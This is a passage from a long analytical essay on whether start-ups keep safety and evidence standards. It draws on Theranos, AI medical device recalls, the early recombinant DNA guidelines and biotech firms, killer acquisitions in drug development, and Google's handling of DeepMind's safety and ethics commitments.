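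The patch became a desktop machine, and in 2013 Theranos began testing customers of the pharmacy chain Walgreens. It eventually had 45 centres in the chain's stores, most of them in Arizona. According to *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the federal appeals court's opinion on the case, Theranos had developed about 300 tests for small samples but only ever ran 12 of them on its own machine, the Edison. It ran the others on machines from other manufacturers, some of which it had modified. When investors came for demonstrations, staff made the Theranos device appear to be working while other companies' machines tested some of the visitors' blood.

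Theranos had records that looked like validation, but some were false. In one experiment, its Edison blood-testing device detected 65% of the samples with syphilis on the first run and 80% on the second, according to Tyler Shultz, a biologist who worked on it. The company's validation report put the figure at 95%. Erika Cheung, a laboratory associate, saw the Edison twice fail a check on a sample with a known amount of vitamin D. A colleague then deleted two data points as outliers, tested the patient's blood and sent out the result. Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, also gave Walgreens and investors favourable reports on the technology with the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies, and called them independent validation. She had added the logos herself, and the companies had not validated anything.

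Theranos kept the Edison in its own laboratory and did not sell it, so it could offer the tests without first showing the FDA that they worked. Its small blood vial, the Nanotainer, was harder to keep outside FDA review. Theranos had listed the vial as a low-risk device that needed no clearance, RAPS reported, but FDA inspectors decided in 2015 that it belonged in a higher class. They also noted that Theranos had not validated a device's design under real or simulated conditions of use (FDA, 2015). Theranos told Fortune (2015) that it had already been working on the move from laboratory rules to the FDA's. By then it had one FDA clearance, for a herpes test, granted in July 2015 after 232 days (510k Database, *K143236 Theranos Herpes Simplex Virus-1 IgG Assay*).

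The gap explains how Theranos could start testing patients so early, but the company also evaded rules that did apply. Every clinical laboratory must undergo proficiency testing (PT) three times a year, analyzing samples whose contents only an outside agency knows. For these samples, Theranos reported results from commercial machines it had bought, although it was testing many patients on the Edison. Shultz described this to a New York State official without naming the company, and the official called it "a form of PT cheating." An FDA review before launch would have forced Theranos to produce its data years earlier, but a company willing to falsify a validation report might have falsified that data too.

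Staff, a newspaper and inspectors exposed Theranos. Shultz and the former laboratory director Adam Rosendorff gave information to John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*, who published his first article in October 2015. Cheung wrote to CMS, whose inspectors arrived unannounced that September and returned two months later. They found "immediate jeopardy" to patients' health. A new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, then reviewed the Edison's quality data for 2014 and 2015, and the laboratory concluded that every result from the machine might have affected a patient. Theranos cancelled tens of thousands of results. In July 2016 CMS barred it from running a laboratory, and in 2018 the company dissolved.

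Scientists had objected long before the inspectors came. McGinn describes ten scientists and engineers who raised concerns or refused to go along, some as early as the 2000s, and eight of them resigned. McGinn picked them because they behaved well, so they can't show how most of the staff behaved. Still, they fit the carried-norms view, including its claim that standards last only while owners support them. Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, ignored the complaints or reprimanded the people who made them, and Theranos threatened to sue both Shultz and Cheung. The objectors' standards protected patients only after they had left and told outsiders.

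Theranos also gives more support than its fame suggests to the view that investors and business partners discipline start-ups. Its value rose from $200 million in 2007 to $9 billion in 2014, but *Sorry you asked?*, an article on the law of diagnostic patents, notes that little of its money came from venture capital firms. Most investors were wealthy individuals such as Rupert Murdoch and Betsy DeVos, and large drug companies mostly stayed away. A Pfizer representative testified that Theranos had answered technical questions evasively, and the two companies did no meaningful business after 2008. But Pfizer's doubts stayed private, and five years later Theranos was still raising money and had Pfizer's logo on one of its reports.

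In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of three counts of wire fraud against them, but acquitted her of the charges concerning patients. Another jury convicted Balwani on all 12 counts, including those about patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million. *Order and Amended Opinion* (Nguyen, 2025) upheld the convictions for a second time in December 2025, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear Balwani's appeal (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*). Holmes is due to move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (Faheid, 2026).

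### How unusual Theranos was

Most start-ups do not fake demonstrations, so it is more useful to ask how many sell health products with as little public evidence as Theranos had. A 2019 study by Ioana Cristea, Eli Cahan and John Ioannidis found few peer-reviewed papers from highly valued health start-ups, but this doesn't settle the question, because a company may have good data that it has shown only to the FDA or to its customers. In one young industry, measuring chemicals in the blood for researchers, many companies publish papers as part of their business strategy because independent scientific support helps them sell, according to *Metabolic profiling*.

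*Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups* (Day, Shah and colleagues, 2022) uses a measure that doesn't depend on journals. The study covered 224 American companies that sold digital products for preventing, diagnosing or treating illness and had raised at least $2 million in a funding round. Each company's "clinical robustness" score was the number of clinical trials the company had registered plus the number of applications it had made to the FDA. A company with two trials and one 510(k) application would score three.

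The median score was 1, with 98 companies (44%) scoring zero and 45 (20%) scoring five or more. Thirty-two of the companies that scored zero still made numerical claims about patients' health on their websites. The amount a company had raised explained only about 8% of the variation in scores, so investors were apparently not paying for this kind of evidence. They may have been paying for what they expected the company to become.

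Companies that sold to employers had the highest average score, 3.1, compared with 2.2 for those that sold to consumers. Day and colleagues suggest that employers may be more demanding customers. That would roughly fit the regulation view, which predicts that a start-up outside the rules does about as much testing as its customers ask for. But fewer than 12% of the companies sold to employers, so the comparison is weak.

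Four employees of Included Health, an online medical care company, objected to the score in *A Narrow Definition of Clinical Robustness* (Marshall, Yurkovic and colleagues, 2023). They argued that many digital health services don't need FDA approval and shouldn't lose marks for not seeking it. They wanted the score to include accreditation, checks by outside organisations and peer-reviewed studies. Their company had run a randomised trial that reduced antibiotic prescribing, and they said a count based on the trial register would miss research like this.

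Day and colleagues had defended their choice in the original paper because publications appear late and don't always concern patients' health. The objection is fair for companies that provide care instead of selling a device, and some of the 98 companies that scored zero probably had other evidence. A crude score would also hide any real link between evidence and funding. But the score can also be too high. A trial that shows a product doesn't work counts as much as one that shows it does, and a 510(k) application may contain no data from patients.

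*Voice is the New Blood* (Blatter, Gallois and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, suggests what companies leave out when nobody sets a standard. It covers the websites of 25 start-ups that use AI to detect illness from a person's voice. Most of the companies promised accurate or objective results, but 17 (68%) said nothing about the recordings used to train their systems, and only one explained its data collection thoroughly. Without that information, a doctor can't tell whether the training recordings included people similar to the patient.

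### Recalls of AI devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI medical devices to the FDA's recall records in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in JAMA Health Forum. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

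Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. After adjustment for medical specialty, year of clearance and prior validation, the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for a publicly traded company's device as for a private company's. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the recall odds of devices with some validation. Among the recalled devices, 40% of those from private companies had no validation, compared with 78% from established publicly traded companies and 97% from smaller publicly traded ones.

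Private companies did not do worse than listed ones, which suggests that start-ups were not more careless. Lee and colleagues suspect that pressure from shareholders leads listed companies to launch too early, but there are other possible explanations. A large company's device is in more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault, and a large company may also be better at acting on complaints. The type of product probably matters too. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 903 devices, found that companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, and large listed companies may well make more of the devices that include hardware, such as scanners.

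Ren and colleagues' results also make the benefit of validation look less certain. Companies recalled 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical study and 2.6% of those that had one. After adjusting for other features, the researchers estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance with one, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely. The two studies support testing AI devices on patients before sale, but they don't show that young companies skip this testing more often than old ones.

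### Changing the law as a business plan

Theranos took advantage of an existing gap, while other start-ups set out to change the rules. In their 2017 article "Regulatory Entrepreneurship", the American law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry used that term for a line of business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Their examples include Uber, Airbnb and Tesla. Such a company enters a market where its product is illegal or in a legal grey area and grows quickly, so that it is too big to ban by the time officials react. It then asks its customers to lobby for it.

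Sometimes the law a start-up fights should be repealed. Tesla opposed state laws that stopped carmakers from selling directly to the public, which mainly protected dealers and had little to do with safety. But when a company relies on its customers' support to change a law, popularity can be mistaken for evidence of safety. Ride-hailing passengers can judge whether a ride was cheap and prompt, but not whether the company checks its drivers properly. Someone who receives a wrong blood result usually can't tell that it is wrong, so satisfied customers would not have been evidence that Theranos's tests worked.

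Venture capital suits this strategy because it pays for fast growth before the law is settled. It also makes caution riskier, since a start-up that waits for the law to change may find that a rival has already won the customers.

### Rigour inside, hype outside

Few AI start-ups outside medicine need anyone's permission to sell a product, so they often have no law to change. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young American companies, seven of them in healthcare, about the pressures on their work. Many said they cared about scientific method. They described choosing data carefully and designing proper tests, and one had asked academics to validate the company's models independently.

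Investors and clients often had little interest in the science behind a product or in how its accuracy was measured. Two founders who presented their science heard investors dismiss it as a "science project" or a "high school project". Others said that clients wanted accuracy above 90% and didn't ask what the figure measured. One founder explained that a company could reach that figure by switching from top-3 to top-5 accuracy, which counts a result as correct if the right answer is among the system's first five guesses rather than its first three. This raises the score without changing the system.

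Honest testing could even put a company at a disadvantage. One entrepreneur used varied data so that the model would work for more kinds of people, and its scores looked worse than those of rivals who had used simpler data. Many of the entrepreneurs publicly used the inflated language about AI that they complained about in private. Winecoff and Watkins call this concealment. It is an unusual kind, because the companies were hiding work that was more careful than their marketing suggested.

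These founders were describing their own conduct, and people who volunteer for an interview about their work probably take more care than most. But their accounts support part of the carried-norms view, since they had kept scientific standards for their internal work. The accounts also show a flaw in the discipline view, because investors can punish a false result only if they can recognise one, and several founders thought that most of their investors could not. For this reason, some raised money from the public instead of from venture capitalists, which left them more control over the pace.

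The entrepreneurs had mixed views of regulation. Most supported privacy law, which matched their own values. Those who dealt with the FDA mostly found its process slow and costly, although one thought the evidence it asked for was "relatively low". Another company gave up AI products that its founder believed could save lives, partly because of the cost of approval. Some start-ups worked in legal grey areas and published papers or technical reports to win customers' trust. Publishing these is better than disclosing nothing, but the company chooses what they include.

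Many of these companies also adapted models that universities or large technology companies had trained, a method called transfer learning. This is cheap, but a start-up that tests its own part of a product carefully can still inherit faults from a model it did not build. Start-ups that train frontier models themselves can't blame faults in those models on another developer.

James Bessen, Stephen Michael Impink and Robert Seamans surveyed AI start-ups for *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022) and found that 58% had adopted a set of ethical principles. To find out whether the principles affected what start-ups did, they asked about actions that cost money, such as throwing away training data or turning down business. Start-ups were more likely to have taken such actions if they shared data with large technology companies or had already dealt with the European Union's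 privacy law, the GDPR.

The survey can't show that the law or the partners caused the difference, because large partners may choose companies that are already careful. The result fits what founders told Winecoff and Watkins about privacy, the one area where the founders faced firm rules and mostly approved of them. In both studies, start-ups seem to have acted on their principles most readily when an outsider, such as a regulator or an important partner, was likely to check.

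## Recombinant DNA: safety rules that bound universities but not companies

Biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering before anyone was selling its products. Universities had to follow the rules or risk losing their research grants. Companies got most of their money from investors, and Congress never passed a law applying the rules to them. The early biotechnology industry therefore provides some evidence on whether scientists' own rules last once there is money to be made and nothing compels firms to follow them.

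Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) found a practical way to copy such DNA. They cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can take up, spliced a foreign gene into it and put the ring into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria copy the gene as they multiply. With the right adjustments they also make the protein it encodes, so a vat of bacteria could in principle produce human insulin.

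### The pause and the rules that replaced it

Concerns about recombinant DNA predated the method. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours into *E. coli*. One of her teachers feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer gene among people and phoned Berg to object, and Mertz gave up the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone the kinds of experiment that worried the group most, such as linking animal virus genes to plasmids. The following February they held a conference at Asilomar, California, to decide how the work could safely resume. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the American bioethics commission, nobody is known to have broken the voluntary pause.

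In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) replaced the pause with guidelines that set a level of precaution for each kind of experiment. Physical containment ran from P1, close to ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which needed something like a military germ-warfare laboratory. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria, along with plasmids unlikely to spread to other microbes. NIH had to certify a plasmid before scientists could use it for the more worrying experiments. Each university had a committee to oversee its own laboratories, and a national committee, at first made up of scientists, advised the NIH director.

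NIH enforced the rules through its grants. It held up the recombinant DNA grants of Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist, for five months over a missing agreement, then cleared him. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without telling them what it was and without his university's permission. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department.

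NIH (1976) announced that the guidelines applied to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and that it expected other laboratories to adopt them. The guidelines therefore did not bind companies without NIH funding.

Stanford proposed another way to reach companies, through patent licences. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter calling for the pause, the university applied for a patent on their method. When colleagues objected, Cohen replied that Stanford would require companies that licensed the method to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, finds little evidence that this controlled anything. The patent office did not grant the patent until December 1980, so Stanford had no licence to withhold when the guidelines were strictest.

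### The insulin race

People with diabetes at the time injected insulin from pigs and cattle, and whoever got bacteria to make the human version could expect a large market. The economist Scott Stern compared the main competitors in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (1995). Walter Gilbert led a group at Harvard, and William Rutter and Howard Goodman ran another at UCSF. Both groups competed with Genentech, a start-up that Boyer had founded in 1976 with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson.

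The UCSF group broke the rules by cloning the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. In January 1977 NIH's committee approved the new plasmid, pBR322, pending more data. The news reached San Francisco by telephone, and Axel Ullrich, a researcher in Goodman's laboratory, took it to mean that he could start work, although the NIH director still had to certify the plasmid. On 4 February he and his colleagues learned of the mistake, but they went on examining the bacteria for another month before destroying them in March. In May the group announced its success, and its paper in *Science* reported using an older plasmid, pMB9, which NIH had certified in April.

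In Stern's account, the work stopped when Rutter heard of the breach, and the group then repeated it properly. But according to the 1995 trial ruling in a later patent suit, which Cook-Deegan reprints, the scientists had kept the cloned DNA, and the data in the *Science* paper came from the forbidden plasmid. Goodman had also begun talking to the drug company Eli Lilly and to Genentech within days of confirming the breach. His notes of a call to Genentech include the words "Lay low. Not approved." The judge concluded that commercial interests had driven the continued use of the material.

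An appeals court overturned part of that ruling in 1997. It held that the false statement did not make the patent unenforceable, because a patent examiner would not have decided differently without it. The court still accepted that the group appeared to have used pBR322. The public record was misleading, but the laboratory's internal documentation was good enough for an expert witness to match the published sequences to Ullrich's notebook 18 years later.

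Investors' money had reached this university laboratory while it was still bound by the rules. Competition for credit also played a part, as it did among the structural biologists who rushed their protein structures. Yi cites an observer in Boyer's university laboratory at about this time, who wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Genentech avoided the strictest containment levels by synthesising the gene it needed. Those levels were meant to guard against the danger that a fragment of animal or human DNA might carry an unknown virus or cancer gene along with the desired gene. Boyer had seen breaches disrupt other projects and did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. He hired Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, chemists at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles, to build the gene from off-the-shelf chemicals, so that it would contain only what they had chosen.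 Riggs later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

Stern writes that the guidelines did not cover synthetic DNA, but he also says that Genentech's researchers had to take minimal precautions. The rules probably did apply to synthetic genes but were much lighter, especially since Boyer's laboratory did the early cloning at UCSF, which took NIH money.

The difference in burden was large. Work with natural human genes required a P4 laboratory, so Gilbert's team, then funded by the start-up Biogen, took its experiments to Porton Down, a British military research centre. Ullrich, now working with Lilly's money, went to a company site in France, where the containment rules were slightly looser. Neither trip produced human insulin. Genentech's scientists, working in a rented warehouse in South San Francisco, had bacteria making human insulin by September 1978.

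A synthetic gene carries no unknown DNA, so the guidelines had led a company they did not bind towards a method that removed the main hazard they addressed. Using it was therefore not simply evasion, though it did nothing about any risk from gut bacteria that make a human hormone.

### Congress gives up and Cambridge does not

By March 1977 members of Congress had introduced two bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. Most people thought a law was inevitable, but none of the bills passed. According to Cook-Deegan, this was because NIH added non-scientists to its committee, biologists were coming to agree that accidents were unlikely to be serious, scientific societies lobbied hard, and the first cloned genes drew attention to the benefits of the research.

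Secrecy probably helped too. Rutter had told an NIH deputy director about the UCSF breach in an informal phone call, and later testified that he meant to "convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". The NIH office in charge of the guidelines heard about it only in September 1977, from a reporter for *Science*. Cook-Deegan thinks the news might have led to a stricter law if it had come out that spring, when Congress was deciding whether scientists could regulate themselves.

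In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, who often opposed Harvard, learned that the university planned a P3 laboratory in the middle of the crowded city. The city council halted the more hazardous research and appointed a board of residents, including clerical workers and physicians, to study the danger. On the board's advice, it passed the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which banned P4 work and made the NIH guidelines compulsory. The ordinance relied on the city's power to protect public health, so it applied regardless of who paid for the research.

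That became important in 1980, when Biogen proposed a laboratory in the city. *Hospitality Cambridge Style* (The Harvard Crimson, 1980) reported that Vellucci wanted new rules partly because private corporations would be doing the work. The city also had a gap in its rules to fix. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history based partly on company papers, found that the council had accidentally repealed its 1977 rules a year after passing them. The mistake came to light because of Biogen's letter of inquiry.

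Biogen helped write the replacement rules, which the council passed in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against. They set up a separate process for large-scale work, with annual inspections and health checks for employees. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that firms and institutions would help pay for enforcement. Biogen had mainly objected to a full permit review every year, because it would have let the city close a plant that had cost millions of dollars.

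Biogen had considered neighbouring cities but chose Cambridge because its American advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and because other cities had not yet debated the safety of the research. Another start-up, the Genetics Institute, tried to open in Somerville. In a letter to the city, the company blamed the early safety fears on "left wing radicals" and selfish politicians. Its founder, the Harvard biologist Mark Ptashne, said he would swallow anything the laboratory made. Two hundred residents came to discuss the plan, and the city refused a permit. The company opened in Boston, which passed its own ordinance after protests, and then moved to Cambridge in 1982.

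### Companies that volunteered

NIH invited companies to follow the guidelines voluntarily. A company could set up its own biosafety committee, register its projects and ask NIH for the same approvals as a university, with some protection for trade secrets. A later version of the guidelines still included a section on voluntary compliance (NIH, 1994). A company that ignored the guidelines faced no penalty from NIH, and the first safety frameworks in AI also set no penalty for companies that ignored them.

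Companies most needed NIH's permission to grow larger cultures. University laboratories usually grew less than ten litres of bacteria at a time, and NIH generally required special permission to grow more. A pilot plant needed at least ten times as much, and full production needed thousands of litres. Lilly, which had signed a contract with Genentech to develop human insulin, asked for permission although no law required it to. In *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983), Johnson, Lilly's head of research, described the company's efforts to win acceptance for large-scale work. He also wrote that Lilly had stopped its recombinant DNA work in the 1970s until after the Asilomar conference.

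By its own account, Lilly, a large drug company, kept to the pause even though it had no grants at stake. In 1974 the pause delayed research that was years from producing anything to sell. Lilly would also need FDA approval for its insulin, so it had good reason not to be known for ignoring the government's safety advice.

### Whether the rules were ever tested

Companies may have followed the guidelines because they feared something worse, such as legislation, local opposition or lawsuits. *Pathogen Security* argues that scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting early, and notes that institutions not bound by the guidelines also came to use them. There is good evidence that companies feared local opposition, but much less that they feared lawsuits. Scheffler shows that Biogen accepted strict rules in return for predictability. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* adds that this predictability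 helped companies finance their manufacturing plants.

The other possibility is that the danger was smaller than people had feared, so following the rules soon became only a small burden. Cook-Deegan writes that the supposed hazards "have not proven substantial". Data from the University of Washington in May 1977 showed that even pBR322 was among the safest plasmids available when used in weakened bacteria. That does not excuse Ullrich's group, which could not have known this in February.

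NIH loosened the guidelines as evidence accumulated. Its December 1978 revision moved the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment required for some experiments with a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of all studies used (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

The dates favour this second explanation. The guidelines were at their strictest for about two and a half years, when there were few biotechnology companies. During that time, Genentech worked on a method that avoided the heaviest requirements. Biogen first approached Cambridge in 1980, after the rules it was accepting had become much easier to follow. No start-up with a few months' cash left had to choose between giving up its only product and working in a P4 laboratory.

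The closest thing to a test of the rules came in the universities, and the results were mixed. Gilbert's team moved its work to another country to meet the strictest standard, while the UCSF group kept using material it knew it should not use. NIH's control over grants did not prevent that breach, and its investigation ended with no further action.

In June 1982, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink, although the company had told the city it would sterilise its waste. Biogen said the organism was not dangerous, and its president went out to sample water from the sewers. The company was negotiating with the city over a pilot plant at the time, so it had a strong reason to take the matter seriously.

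Companies in California could more easily avoid such oversight. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly because it expected other towns to demand more regulation. Cetus, another early biotechnology company, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville, next to Berkeley, for similar reasons. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed, hoping the town would not enforce them.

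## What happens to safety work when a company is bought or restructured

Most start-ups that succeed are eventually bought by a larger company. The new owner then decides which projects continue, which staff stay and what happens to the test results. These decisions are easiest to follow in medicine, because commercial databases track each drug project from one owner to the next.

### Buying a rival to shut it down

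In 2013 the American drug company Questcor bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic hormone. Questcor already sold the only drug of that kind in the country, Acthar, which treats rare conditions such as a severe form of epilepsy in babies. Questcor did not go on to develop Synacthen. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) uses that term for deals in which a company buys a smaller one to end a project that might compete with its own products.

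To find out how common such deals are, Cunningham and colleagues followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies had started between 1989 and 2010. About 22% of the projects belonged to companies that were later bought. Nearly a quarter of these acquired projects "overlapped" with the buyer's own work, meaning that the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease in the same way. For each year, the researchers recorded any sign of work on each project, such as a new trial or a patent application. They then compared how this changed after the purchase for overlapping projects, for other acquired projects and for projects that nobody bought.

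In the simplest comparison, overlapping projects were 3.7 percentage points less likely to have any work done on them in a given year after a purchase. That was a fall of roughly a fifth from the normal chance of about 18%. With tighter controls, the fall was 23.4%. The groups had developed at similar rates before the purchase, so buyers weren't just picking up projects already in decline.

If killer acquisitions always stop work at once, and all other overlapping projects do as well as non-overlapping ones, then about 23% of overlapping purchases must be killer acquisitions to explain the shortfall. Since nearly a quarter of purchases overlap, that is a little over 5% of all purchases. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 5.3% to 7.4%, or 46 to 63 purchases a year.

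In *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, the economist Jason Albert offers a more innocent explanation. A company that already sells a similar drug knows the science, so it may realise sooner that the new drug won't work. He also notes that the main measure is activity, not whether drugs reach patients, and that most acquired projects stop regardless of who buys them.

Cunningham and colleagues found the same pattern when the acquired company had only one drug. This shows that buyers weren't just keeping the best of several projects, but it doesn't answer Albert, because a buyer can still see that a single drug is weak. The study's other results are harder for him to explain. The fall was concentrated where the buyer faced little competition and its own patent had years left to run, although expertise should be just as useful when a patent is about to expire. Overlapping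 purchases also clustered just below the price at which American companies must notify the competition authorities. According to the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, 1.8% of the drugs in deals just under that limit reached the market, compared with 9.1% of those just over it. They found no such gap around an invented limit at a different price.

A study for the European Commission shows how hard it is to prove a motive in any single deal. *Ex-post evaluation* (Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues, 2024) identified 240 deals from 2014 to 2018 that brought together closely competing drug projects. After 89 of them, a company dropped one of the projects and public data showed no clear technical or safety reason. The researchers examined many of these cases individually, but without the companies' internal papers they could rarely confirm or rule out a killer acquisition.

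This research is mainly about competition. Patients may lose a useful treatment when a buyer closes a project, but nobody receives an unsafe drug as a result. Protecting a rival doesn't guarantee a safe product either. In 2009 Thoratec, which had a monopoly on a type of implanted heart pump in the United States, tried to buy HeartWare, which was testing a competing pump. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, opposed the deal, arguing that patients could lose the life-saving benefits of competition. HeartWare stayed independent, its pump reached the market, and Medtronic later bought the company. The FTC may have been right about competition, but the pump had 26 recalls, according to a study described by Citeline's Medtech Insight, and Medtronic stopped selling it in 2021 after injuries and deaths.

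The research does reveal a problem with documentation. Companies had reported ending only 14% of the projects in Cunningham and colleagues' sample, although earlier work suggests that more than 80% of drugs fail. The researchers had to infer the other terminations from a lack of reports. If a company stopped because a compound damaged the liver, the next company to try something similar may never find out. The people who know why a project ended often leave, too. Only 22% of the acquired companies' inventors went on to work for the buyer. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) also found that more inventors stopped patenting after a takeover.

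### Buying in a hurry

A large drug company normally takes most of a year or longer to license a drug from a start-up. It may look at candidates from 80 to 100 firms to find one or two worth pursuing, then check the science and the patents and negotiate a contract. In *Rushed Innovation*, Manuel Hermosilla of Johns Hopkins University studied what happens when a company has a reason to hurry. An earlier version of the study uses the example of Pfizer, whose heart drug torcetrapib failed in Phase III in 2006. Pfizer's chief executive promised to put more effort into licensing, and five months later the company announced a deal for another cardiovascular drug.

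Hermosilla followed 20 of the largest drug companies from 2000 to 2015, a period with about 400 Phase III failures. The exact date of a failure depends largely on chance, such as how quickly patients enrol, so he could treat each one as a natural experiment. *Negative Shocks May Hit Twice in Pharmaceutical Development* (Hermosilla, 2020) reports that licensing about doubled in the year after a failure, and that drugs licensed in that year were about 10% less likely to reach the market than drugs licensed at other times. The size of the effect on licensing depends on the method. In the earlier version, *Reactive Outsourcing of Technological Innovations* (2018), the chance of licensing rose by almost half, mainly at larger companies.

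This suggests that a company under pressure checks a start-up's work less carefully. But Hermosilla could not observe the checks, and the published abstract of *Rushed Innovation* emphasizes poor contracts more, which can lead to later disputes between the partners. A bad choice mostly harms the company and the trial volunteers, as it does when start-ups keep developing weak drug candidates.

Without that pressure, buyers seem to choose well. Da Rin and colleagues found that, at the time of the deal, industry analysts had rated licensed drugs as more likely to be approved than comparable in-house drugs, and that companies that spent more on their own research picked better drugs to license.

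A buyer can also find problems that nobody else has noticed. The Japanese company Olympus agreed to pay up to $370 million, including $255.5 million at closing, for Taewoong Medical, a South Korean maker of stents, the mesh tubes that hold open a blocked passage in the body. After the deal closed, Olympus found problems with the integrity of the product data. It cancelled the purchase in March 2024, and European Pharmaceutical Review reported that the former owners had refunded its money. The discipline view predicts this kind of check, but it came late, and most buyers cannot undo a purchase after closing.

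### Recalls after a takeover

Research on medical devices gives more direct evidence about safety. *Fast or Furious* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2020) matched acquisitions by American device makers with product recalls. Companies that made more acquisitions had more recalls, and new products from acquired companies were more likely to have defects. The risk was lower when the buyer and the acquired company worked in the same technology. Recalls of acquired products also took longer to resolve, perhaps because the people who understood the design had left or the buyer didn't know the product's history well.

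*Negative consequences of being acquired on new product quality* (2023), a second paper by the same researchers, attributes the lower quality to poor coordination, because a takeover disrupts the acquired company's routines for developing products. It found that the effect depended partly on whether the acquired company's chief executive stayed, which fits the carried-norms view.

Kim and colleagues have so far published these results as conference abstracts that don't give the size of the effects. They adjusted statistically for the possibility that buyers choose riskier companies. But wider sales under a large owner could explain some of the recalls, as they could for AI devices.

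### DeepMind's promises

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. DeepMind's founders agreed to the sale on condition that Google set up an ethics board, and co-founder Demis Hassabis later said that the terms ruled out military use of DeepMind's technology. 9to5Google, citing The Economist's magazine *1843*, reported that the two companies also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) that DeepMind might build. Google did not disclose who sat on the board.

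A safety promise made in the sale of a company is normally a contract between the buyer and the seller, so patients, users and the public can't enforce it. Once the sale is complete, the founders are the people best placed to object, but they now work for the buyer.

DeepMind's health work had more visible oversight. The company developed an app called Streams with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust that had given it the records of about 1.6 million patients. In 2017 Britain's data regulator ruled that the trust had broken data protection law by sharing them. By then DeepMind had appointed a panel of outside reviewers, whose published reports included criticism of the company. In November 2018, years after buying DeepMind, Google took over the Streams team, which ended the panel and its public reports.

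DeepMind's managers meanwhile sought a legal structure that would make them more independent, and their proposals included a partial spin-out and a form used by non-profit groups. Google ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021) reported that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of both. The merged group then built Gemini, Google's main AI product, so the people who were supposed to keep some distance from Google's commercial plans became responsible for a large part of them.

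In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes sending Hassabis a proposal for limits on military use, which senior policy staff did not address before Google signed a contract with the Pentagon. The writer says the contract had no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and complains that an internal route for raising concerns existed but had no effect. This account gives one side of a dispute.

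In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in a restructuring that *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) linked to delayed models and senior departures. Later that month, *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that Google was moving about 90 AI responsibility staff into the group that handles its lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to identify risks in new models. The move may instead give the team more influence across Google, but staff who report to the people responsible for a company's political reputation have a less clear incentive to look for problems.

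### Character.AI and the licence-and-hire deal

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on a chatbot that could hold open-ended conversations and later became LaMDA. Google would not release it to the public because of concerns about safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Shazeer later said that big companies faced too much brand risk to launch anything fun.

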